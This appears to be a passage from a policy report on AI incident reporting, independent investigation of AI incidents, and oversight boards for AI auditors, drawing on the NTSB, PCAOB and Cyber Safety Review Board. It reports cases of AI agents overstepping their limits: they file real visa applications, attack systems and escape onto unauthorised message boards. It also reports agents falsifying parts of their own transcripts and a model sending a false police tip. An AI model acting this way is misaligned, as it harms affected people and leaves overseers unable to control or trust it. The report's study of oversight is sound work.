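| Rate of wrongful rejection | 0.2% | 2.4% |

An applicant is 12 times as likely to be wrongly rejected by Tool B as by Tool A, yet Tool A draws almost seven times as many complaints. Even if the regulator adjusted for the number of people each tool had screened, Tool B would look only six times worse, because the people it wrongly rejects complain half as often.

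Tool A might still be the right one to audit first, since it has harmed more than three times as many people. Tool B is the better choice if the aim is to find products too inaccurate to use. A regulator has to decide whether the number of people harmed or the tool's inaccuracy matters more before it can rank the complaints.

Auditing a random sample of each tool's decisions would give an estimate of its error rate. Comparing those rates with the number of complaints would also show how often wronged applicants complain. A regulator should therefore spend part of its audit budget on systems chosen at random, including some that nobody has complained about.

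### What the public databases can do

Two public collections already track AI incidents in general. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public and relies mainly on press coverage. It held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD's monitor searches the web for news stories and classifies them automatically.

These collections are good at showing that a kind of failure has happened. A hospital considering a new tool can look up what went wrong elsewhere, and a journalist can check whether a company has had similar problems before. But the collections are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, as Abraham and colleagues found when they compared the AI Incident Database with official records on self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total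 mileage every year.

From January 2019 to February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never listed more than four incidents in a month. The state recorded at least one collision every month, but the database listed none in more than half of the months. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of this gap is expected, since few newspapers cover minor collisions. Still, using the database to judge when the cars were becoming more dangerous would have been little better than guessing.

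In the four years with mileage data, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, but nobody could have checked for it without the mileage data.

The researchers see some use in the database. By combining individual entries with their knowledge of the industry, they could identify when the companies Waymo and Cruise had expanded or withdrawn, and so when the public's exposure had changed. The danger is that readers treat a catalogue of incidents as a measurement of how common they are. Early in 2026 the database's blog stated that deepfake fraud had become a "default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

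Wei and Heim add that these databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society rather than industry or government. Croxton and colleagues note that both collections depend on their organisations' continued support. A hub established by law would be more secure and could promise to keep sensitive details confidential, which should bring in reports of some incidents that never reach the press.

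An official hub would not be enough to fix the problem of rates, however, because the proposed hub is voluntary and a screening company could decline to say how many people it had screened. California has mileage figures for self-driving cars because the law requires companies to report them and penalises those that don't. A national system could keep complaints voluntary but similarly require companies to report how often customers use any tool that makes decisions about people's housing, jobs or credit. This would be little extra work for them, since many already charge by the number of checks.

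## Independent investigation after an incident

Anthropic needed to report only that a practice visa form failed to load and that a model then filed 20 real applications. From that, a regulator would learn what went wrong but not why. An investigator would ask why the model treated a live government website as an acceptable substitute, why the test let it reach one, and why 19 more applications could be filed in August after the first in May. Answering these questions could mean interviewing staff, re-running the test and examining how Anthropic had trained the model.

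State laws in California, New York and Illinois require an incident report, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that they don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence a developer must keep. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation either, according to GovAI. Regulators can make their own inquiries, as the EU's AI Office did after the Hugging Face intrusion, but they mainly look for breaches of the law. Developers largely decide how thoroughly anyone investigates the cause.

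In 2024 CSET proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts had called for a new federal investigative agency after that summer's escapes. The United States has had such an agency for transport for decades.

### How the transport safety board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, along with major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Federal rules require an airline to preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and flight records until the board takes custody of them. Investigators can then enter the site, copy company records and subpoena documents and witnesses. The board alone decides who tests a damaged part and how.

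These powers can't recover evidence that no longer exists. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the event before anyone switched it off. Boeing couldn't find any record of its staff removing the panel at the factory.

The board doesn't have experts on every aircraft, so it borrows them through the party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and often the unions to join the investigation as parties, and their engineers help establish the facts in groups led by the board's investigators. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. The parties can propose findings, but the board does the analysis and writes the report. It can expel a party, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after the company released information about a fatal crash that the board was still investigating.

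The National Transportation Safety Board began inside the Department of Transportation, and a 1974 law made it fully independent of the department. The independence matters because the board sometimes finds that weak regulation by the FAA, which is part of the department, contributed to a crash. An agency investigating its own rules would be tempted to blame the pilot. The board still isn't completely separate from the executive branch, since the president appoints its members, and President Trump removed its vice chair in May 2025.

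Federal law also keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages. A victim's family can't show a jury the board's conclusion about the cause, but it can use the flight data, because courts admit the investigators' factual reports. The rule gives companies less reason to treat the investigators as opponents.

The board can recommend changes but can't order them. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, and give reasons if it refuses them. The board has said that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, but some take years. In July 2026, the board's chair pressed Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

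### Six days at OpenAI

The nearest equivalent in AI so far is the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, which produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

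OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. OpenAI chose 26 June as the date when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, but the researchers had no remit to check whether this had happened earlier.

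The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The researchers could therefore establish in great detail what the agents did, but only some of the reasons why.

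The limits on which subjects the researchers could examine probably mattered more than the limits on dates. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list several chances OpenAI had to spot the activity. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. An automated security flag led another team to related evidence on 27 June, and on 5 July an outage triggered a security incident. The June and July warnings fell within the dates OpenAI set, but the researchers had no remit to judge how the company responded to them. An investigator from the transport board would examine that response, including why three warnings in six weeks weren't enough.

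#### What arrived late or not at all

The researchers began with a partial copy of the message board and about 80 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts during the first visit, which was meant to be the only one. The full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day of that visit.

On 3 August the researchers asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, because collecting everything would have taken much longer, and invited them back to study the data already collected. During that second visit, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant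 activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search similar to one the researchers had proposed. The researchers already had some of these, and the combined set held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as writing that the researchers' understanding of the events "shifted greatly" during this visit. For example, the researchers learned only then that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, they would have had to draw conclusions from a minority of the evidence.

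Just before the inquiry, METR described what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises these requirements, and the table compares them with what the researchers got.

| What METR wanted | What the researchers got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents, but not the unreleased model behind the other 95% |
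| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data, and ideally experiments that remove parts of it | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outside researchers also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data.

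#### Relying on AI to read the records

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so three people could read only a fraction of them. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. People then checked selected passages, which were often hard to follow out of context.

METR reported several problems with the exercise, which Greenblatt half-jokingly called a "slop-vestigation". One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour look more innocent. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

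METR also thinks it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Future inquiries will probably need AI too, since agents can produce records much faster than people can read them. An investigator could reduce the risk by comparing answers from several developers' models, but only if the company under investigation allows its records to go to a competitor's model. More time would also help, and METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

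#### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR had seen the removed material.

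OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The company published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The researchers had not seen it in advance and were not asked to confirm its claims.

### Whether a company should choose its investigators

METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had no duty to give outsiders access, but it did so while its own investigation was still going on. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and twice extended the work when the researchers found gaps. Its staff also made time to answer questions, whereas a company under subpoena might have responded through its lawyers.

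Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI also decides what to do about the findings, and the same will be true after the next incident unless the rules change. Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer.

The best evidence for the critics is a footnote in METR's report. The researchers write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment removed one reason to be lenient, but METR still needed OpenAI and its competitors to let it in next time. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't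 need their permission.

Investigators can have that right and still get the staff's cooperation. The transport board can subpoena Boeing and also work alongside Boeing's engineers, partly because the engineers know that the board will investigate with or without them. The OpenAI inquiry provides a practical record of which data investigators should request on the first day, but it is a poor model for who should control the terms of an investigation.

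### What GovAI would require

GovAI's September 2026 brief, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends compulsory independent investigation of "sufficiently serious" incidents, including near misses. Investigating near misses has a precedent in aviation. In 2023 the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a near-collision between a cargo plane and a passenger jet in Austin, Texas, in which nobody was hurt.

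The threshold for an independent investigation would have to be fairly high, because few people can do this work. In May 2026 METR published a review of 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Assigning three people to each incident for six days would take almost 800 person-days, excluding report writing, and six days would be too short for a difficult case. METR suggests that companies log every such incident and reserve deep investigation for the worst. A reasonable starting point would be to investigate any case in which an agent broke into someone else's system, or would have done so if that system's defences had been weaker. A public body should decide whether a case qualifies, because the developer has an interest in avoiding investigation.

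#### Keeping the evidence

GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible. The Hugging Face case shows the need for both. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were behind the hack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

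The transcripts didn't show the time of each action, so the researchers estimated it from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. Resets of the agents' computing environments had also erased an estimated 3–4% of the activity. To reduce such gaps, a law could require time-stamped logs stored where the agents can't alter them. It could also require a record of the exact version of each model and the settings of the test.

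It could also require the developer to keep a working copy of the model. OpenAI locked its model away as a sensible precaution, but this meant that investigators studying the agents' behaviour could not test how they would act in slightly different circumstances. A secure, isolated facility would let investigators run these tests while keeping the model contained.

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal, would have a developer spend the first six hours securing logs and recording model versions before trying to explain the incident. The aim is to save the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

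A duty to preserve evidence would sometimes begin too late if it began only when the developer discovered an incident. Anthropic took about two months to detect that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would lose the evidence of a similar event before anyone knew to save it. Developers therefore need to keep some records routinely, for longer than they usually take to notice a problem. Storage would cost money, and keeping customers' conversations for longer would raise privacy concerns. Neither objection is strong for internal tests, which don't involve customers.

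#### Checking the fixes

After an investigation, GovAI would require the developer to make a plan to fix the failures. Someone would then check that the developer had carried out the plan, and other developers would receive the lessons. This goes further than the transport board's system, which lets recipients decline recommendations.

The check would have to cover whether the plan is adequate as well as whether the developer followed it. Otherwise, a developer could pass by promising to block the particular website its agent had misused and then doing so. METR's description of a full investigation includes asking whether the planned measures would reliably address the root causes, which nobody asked in the OpenAI inquiry. A regulator should probably hold the power to demand a better plan. The transport board's separation from enforcement helps people speak candidly to it, and an investigator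 that also enforced the rules would lose some of that candour.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In cybersecurity, a field closely related to AI, the United States has already tried an investigating body without strong legal powers. In 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Its members were senior officials and private-sector experts who served part-time. It had no subpoena power, and a later administration could end it because it was created by executive order rather than by law.

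The board completed three reviews, first of a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, then of the hacking group Lapsus$, and finally of a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. It never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, although Biden had ordered it to review that hack first.

The board's review of Microsoft, published in April 2024, shows what such a body can do. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also questioned Microsoft about its public explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial digital key. Microsoft admitted to the board that it had no evidence for this explanation, and corrected it in March 2024, about six months after publishing it. In May 2024 Microsoft said it would adopt the board's recommendations and tie part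 of executives' pay to security.

Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate. The federal government was one of its largest customers as well as a victim of the hack, and a refusal would have been embarrassing. A frontier developer with large government contracts might cooperate for the same reasons, but a smaller company, or one facing criminal charges, might not. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

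The board's weak legal basis ultimately mattered more than its inability to compel evidence. In January 2025, on the first day of the new Trump administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never finished. A law creating the board would not have guaranteed its survival, but it would have made ending the board slower and more public. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties proposed a new board in November 2026 that would also cover AI.

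### Leicht's plan for third-party evaluators

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that Congress will act in time and proposes a system that could start without legislation. The White House would tell developers that it expects them to admit outside evaluators such as METR. After an incident, an official would phone the company's chief executive and ask for an investigation. Evaluators would also work inside the companies permanently, with access to staff chats and logs, so they could warn the government before an incident.

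Leicht gives several reasons for using outside organisations. The government has too few experts, and its departments are competing for control of AI policy, so expertise built up in one department could be wasted if another won. Evaluators already know the developers' staff and have their trust. Leicht also thinks it would be too intrusive to put government officials inside private companies.

The plan would fix some of what went wrong at OpenAI. A company would find it harder to limit the dates and questions an inquiry covered if the White House had requested it, and evaluators already on site wouldn't have to wait two weeks for the data. Leicht expects that evaluators could also be tougher on their hosts once their access no longer depended on an invitation. But they would still become sympathetic to the people they work beside, and Leicht accepts that rotating staff and involving more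 organisations would only partly solve this. The government would also have to supervise the evaluators, which requires some of the expertise it lacks.

GovAI's approach would require an investigation whenever an incident met a legal threshold. Under Leicht's approach, an official would decide each time, so an administration could decline to investigate a company it favoured, or threaten an investigation to win a concession on something else. The arrangement would also be easy to abandon, as the cyber board was. Leicht calls government by phone call "objectionable" and would prefer a law, but considers this approach the only option likely to be available soon.

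Neither approach can work without enough investigators. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, followed at some distance by Apollo Research, another evaluation group. If two developers had serious incidents in the same month, METR might have to choose which one to investigate.

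## What an audit oversight board would do

Suppose a certified auditor reports that a tenant-screening tool attaches a criminal record to the wrong person once in 1,000 checks. Landlords who use the tool can't tell whether the auditor tested it properly. An inspector from an audit oversight board could read the auditor's files and find that the test sample contained few applicants with common surnames, whom the tool is most likely to confuse with other people. The board could make the auditor redo the work or, if the auditor often did such careless work, withdraw the auditor's certificate.

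An audit oversight board would certify auditors, set the standards they must follow, inspect some of their finished audits and discipline auditors who fall short of those standards. It wouldn't audit AI companies itself, so in this example it would know that the auditor's figure was unreliable but wouldn't know the tool's true error rate.

Several other bodies do work that is easy to confuse with this.

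| Body | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit oversight board | Auditors and their work | Certify and discipline auditors |
| Regulator | Companies and their products | Order changes and impose fines |
| Accident investigator | One event and its causes | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| Advisory council | Whatever the government asks about | Give advice |
| Company safety committee | The company's own systems | Whatever the company allows |

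Stopping the release of a dangerous model is a job for a regulator, not an audit oversight board. Even after the board had disciplined the careless auditor, landlords could keep using the screening tool until a regulator stepped in.

### The accounting board

The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and another accounting scandal at the telephone company WorldCom. Raji and colleagues recount that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing, and that Andersen feared losing a lucrative client.

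Andersen's fees are only part of the explanation. Demetrios Logothetis, the board's chairman, said in a June 2026 speech (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*) that Andersen's local offices had become so independent that the firm's leaders struggled to enforce its standards. He added that even when people at the firm knew the right accounting answer, nothing ensured that it would prevail. The board therefore examines both a firm's audits and how it manages its auditors.

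Firms must register with the board before they can audit listed companies. Under the statute, the board can set standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence, and bring disciplinary cases.

#### How an inspection runs

According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the board inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and most other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of the firm's finished audits to review, partly at random and partly by risk, and the firm has no say. They can choose an audit that is the subject of a lawsuit, under the law in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*.

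The inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which record what the auditors checked, and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm. If they still think there is a problem, they describe it in writing and the firm can reply. The board then decides whether to include the deficiency in the inspection report. It can also refer serious matters to its own enforcement staff or to other authorities.

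The inspectors mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They often can't tell whether the opinion was correct, because they see only the records the auditor kept and what the company has published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

This limit could be more severe for AI, because an auditor with mediated access might keep little more than a list of scores. To make an inspection worthwhile, a board would have to require auditors to keep the test inputs, the outputs and a record of the exact system version they tested.

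#### Why some defects stay secret

The first part of an inspection report is public and lists deficiencies in individual audits. It identifies each client by a letter and an industry sector, but leaves out the sector if it could reveal who the client is. The second part covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, such as poor staff supervision, and is secret at first. If the firm fixes these weaknesses to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, the board never publishes them.

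The PCAOB's *Board Issues Releases on Process for Firms to Address Quality Control Criticisms* calls this arrangement "incentive-based". The firm has a year to fix the weaknesses and keep the criticisms private. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, issued in 2011 about Deloitte, explained that the board publishes its criticisms when a firm has not taken meaningful enough steps. But a company choosing an auditor during that year doesn't know about the weaknesses, and will never learn of them if the firm fixes them in time.

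A year would be too long for frontier AI, where some audit findings could go out of date within weeks. If a certified auditor's method for detecting dangerous behaviour didn't work, every developer that had relied on it would need to know immediately. A board could tell them and their regulator at once and still give the auditor a few months before naming it publicly.

### Whether inspection improves audits

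The evidence from accounting is fairly encouraging, though researchers can rarely observe audit quality directly. Instead they measure, for example, how often auditors issue a "going concern" opinion, which warns that a client might not survive the coming year. An auditor who wants to please a client has a reason to withhold this warning.

In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox studied auditors with fewer than 100 clients, more than 600 of which left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left had worse inspection and peer review reports than those that stayed, and were more likely to have avoided peer reviews or broken the board's rules. Their former clients were then more likely to receive going concern opinions from new auditors. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved audit quality by driving out bad auditors.

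That conclusion can be challenged because some of these measures could reflect an auditor's willingness to accept supervision more than its skill. An auditor that ignores the board's rules may simply be planning to leave. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, used two measures that don't depend on the auditor's attitude to the board: how often clients had to correct their accounts, and how far clients' profits rested on discretionary accounting estimates. On these measures, the auditors that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them.

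Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors from their own countries, and some governments don't let the American audit oversight board, the PCAOB, inspect those auditors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared the auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection issued going concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. There was no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were better to start with. The benefit also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

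Inspections may also improve audits that the inspectors never review. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. Audits of these companies improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditors, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. A plausible reason is that when a firm changes its methods or training after an inspection, the changes apply to all its clients.

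Two other studies examined how auditors and investors respond. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2015), DeFond and Lennox found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in internal control audits, auditors later issued more adverse opinions to clients that deserved them. Audit fees also rose. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2015), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett compared companies that inspections began to affect at different times. Markets responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections took effect, as would be expected if investors trusted the figures more.

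How often the board inspects may matter too. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* links more frequent inspection to more rigorous decisions by auditors at small and midsize firms. But Aobdia tested the common measures of audit quality, found some less valid than others, and advised caution about some earlier results. Lamoreaux's finding is more convincing than most because three different measures support it.

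The board's inspection results are less useful for measuring progress. Cohn's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (August 2026) reported better results for the six largest firms. Their audits may have improved, but inspectors don't choose a representative sample, so a change in the mix of audits inspected could also explain the results. Logothetis acknowledges that the board infers much about whole firms from a limited set of audits, with little direct testing of how the firms control quality. He wants inspectors to focus on each firm's quality control and use individual audits to check it. This could mean inspecting more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

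An AI board might be able to inspect every major audit of frontier models, at least at first, because so few companies develop them. It would need to sample audits of hiring and screening tools, which far more companies make and use.

### How well the comparison holds for AI

The case for copying the accounting board rests on three premises: that people who rely on audits can't judge their quality, that competition for clients rewards lenient auditors, and that public inspection corrects the problem.

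The first premise is at least as true of AI as of accounting. Clearview AI, the face recognition company, claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. A police department would have to know the method well to see what it left out. Raji and colleagues point out that the method did not address how the company had obtained people's photographs. The hiring company pymetrics promoted a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and that its own employees had co-written, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?*. The pymetrics auditors did publish their full method and results, so other researchers could criticise them, which outsiders can't do when the evidence is confidential.

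Publishing inspection results doesn't fully solve this problem. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites earlier research that found little evidence that bad inspection reports lead clients to change auditors. Some people who need the reports also have to ask for them, as a speaker named Goldman said he did at an event covered in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*. He suggested requiring audit firms to give the reports every year to audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's auditor. An AI board therefore couldn't rely on customers to punish bad auditors and would need to discipline them itself.

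The second premise also has support from outside accounting. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which car owners were less likely to return to emissions testing stations that had failed their vehicles. Companies that sell hiring or screening tools can choose among auditors in the same way. Frontier developers have less choice for now, because few organisations can audit them. But METR's concern for its relationships with developers shows that an auditor can feel pressure even when it has few rivals.

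The premise doesn't fit auditors who have no client. A journalist who tests a screening tool gains nothing from being lenient with its maker, and may be tempted to exaggerate its flaws. A board that supervised auditors with and without clients would have to check for both understated and exaggerated problems.

The third premise is the least certain. In accounting, bad auditors could leave the market because others were ready to take their clients. If a strict AI board drove out a few of the organisations that can examine frontier models, there might be nobody left to do the work. Inspection also makes audits more expensive, and a large developer can afford the expense more easily than a small group of volunteers can.

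### Standards for the board to enforce

The most serious objection is that the accounting board had settled standards to enforce and an AI board wouldn't. Accounting has one set of rules for how companies prepare their accounts and another for how auditors check them. Both existed before Enron collapsed, and the new board began by adopting the profession's auditing standards.

AI has few equivalents of either. In 2022 *Who Audits the Auditors?* found few widely adopted standards and little consensus on how to design an audit. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told its authors that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". There is still no accepted standard, for example, for how much of the AI's reading the outside investigators at OpenAI should have checked themselves.

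The objection applies less to some parts of an audit than to others. A board could start with rules about auditors' conduct, which don't depend on agreement about what makes an AI system safe or fair. It could require auditors to disclose who paid them, explain how they chose their sample and state what they couldn't examine. These rules would have exposed the main problems with the audits of HireVue and pymetrics.

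An auditor also needs a standard to judge the system against. For tenant screening, existing housing and consumer law provides part of that standard. Frontier developers publish their own safety frameworks, and an auditor can check whether they follow them, but a developer that promises little can pass easily. Legislators or a regulator should decide what developers ought to promise. If the board made that decision, it would be setting rules for AI companies as well as for auditors.

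More detailed standards can make audits better or worse. When Belgium moved to more rule-based audit standards, errors fell and auditors became more independent, according to a study that Raji and colleagues cite. But they also cite research warning that very detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes and neglect the skills they need for unusual cases. Detailed rules therefore suit audits of a screening tool, whose likely errors are well known. They suit audits of a new frontier model less well, because the most important finding may be something the rules didn't anticipate.

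### Certifying auditors

When a government licenses a profession, only people with a licence may practise it. Accreditation is usually less restrictive. A professional or other non-governmental body vouches for people who meet its requirements, but others may still be free to do the work.

The evidence that licensing improves quality is weak. Raji and colleagues review several studies in which changing the licensing requirements for American accountants did not meaningfully affect their quality. Stricter rules for dentists did not improve patients' average dental health. One study found that stricter licensing for teachers was associated with a wider spread of pupils' test scores, while another found no effect on scores.

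Licensing also tends to reduce how many people can offer a service, which would be a serious problem in a field as small as AI auditing. For these reasons, Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation with some public oversight. The accounting studies support this preference, since the gains they found came from checking finished work, while stricter entry requirements did little. A new board should probably make certification fairly easy to obtain and put most of its effort into inspections.

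Certification would not make auditors agree. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and more consistent. An AI board could also test candidates by giving each of them an identical copy of a system with known flaws and seeing who finds them, which would be hard to do with a restaurant kitchen. It could repeat the test each year with new flaws so that auditors couldn't learn the answers.

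The board also needs grounds for taking away an auditor's certificate. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor refuses to show its records, or if it certified a supplier that the agency later links to an outbreak of food poisoning. Under a similar rule for AI, the board would review an auditor's work if the incident reporting system received a growing number of reports about a tool that had recently passed the auditor's audit. Withdrawal shouldn't be automatic, since a careful audit can miss a rare fault.

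#### Journalists and public-interest groups

Raji and colleagues would certify non-academics as well as academics, partly because academics tend to choose questions new enough to publish. A tenants' group may instead need someone to repeat a routine test on a tool its members encounter every week.

Confidentiality rules could be difficult for some auditors. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor could lose its credentials for selling a company's data to competitors, using it for unrelated work or failing to keep it secure. A fair-housing group could accept those terms, but a newspaper might struggle to, because its reporters would see things they couldn't publish and might later have to prove that a story came from another source.

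One solution is to certify people for particular kinds of work. A newspaper's data team could qualify to test a screening tool with anonymised records, and agree in advance that it may publish the error rates. Examining the internals of a frontier model would require a different certificate with much stricter security. Either certificate should give its holder only extra access. ProPublica analysed court risk scores without anyone's approval, and a rule that only certified auditors may publish such findings would protect companies from the people most likely to embarrass them.

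Despite accreditation's low ranking in its survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends a formal system for evaluating auditors and, potentially, accrediting them.

### Proposals for AI

The concrete proposals differ mainly in which of the four tasks they emphasise. David Manheim, Sammy Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, concentrate on standards. They argue that publishing more audit standards can do harm, because the standards will be inconsistent and soon out of date. They want a permanent board to keep revising the standards. This partly answers the objection that standards are missing, since the board would start by writing them. But auditors could ignore the standards unless the board, or someone else, also inspected their work.

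California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Supporters of this approach often call such bodies independent verification organisations. Developers could have used a system's certification as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

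Under this model, private organisations can update their requirements quickly, without waiting for legislators, and the legal defence would give developers a reason to take part voluntarily. But the defence also makes lenient certification more dangerous. If developers can choose their certifier, the most lenient one will attract business, and its certificates could make it harder for victims to win compensation. The attorney general would have to inspect the certifiers closely, which is most of what an audit oversight board does.

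Miles Brundage's group, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), concentrates on frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers would know from the level how strong a conclusion the audit can support, which they can't learn from a simple pass. A board inspecting an audit could also check whether the auditor did enough work for the level it claimed. Brundage and colleagues want an overseer for auditors, but the levels could be useful even before one exists.

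All of these plans leave most auditing to organisations outside government. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) questions whether that is right for the most dangerous systems. It compares nine audit regimes and finds that public bodies tend to do more of the work themselves when the potential harm to outsiders is high, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and the claims are expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in designing audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors. The comparison describes what governments do and does not show which arrangement works best.

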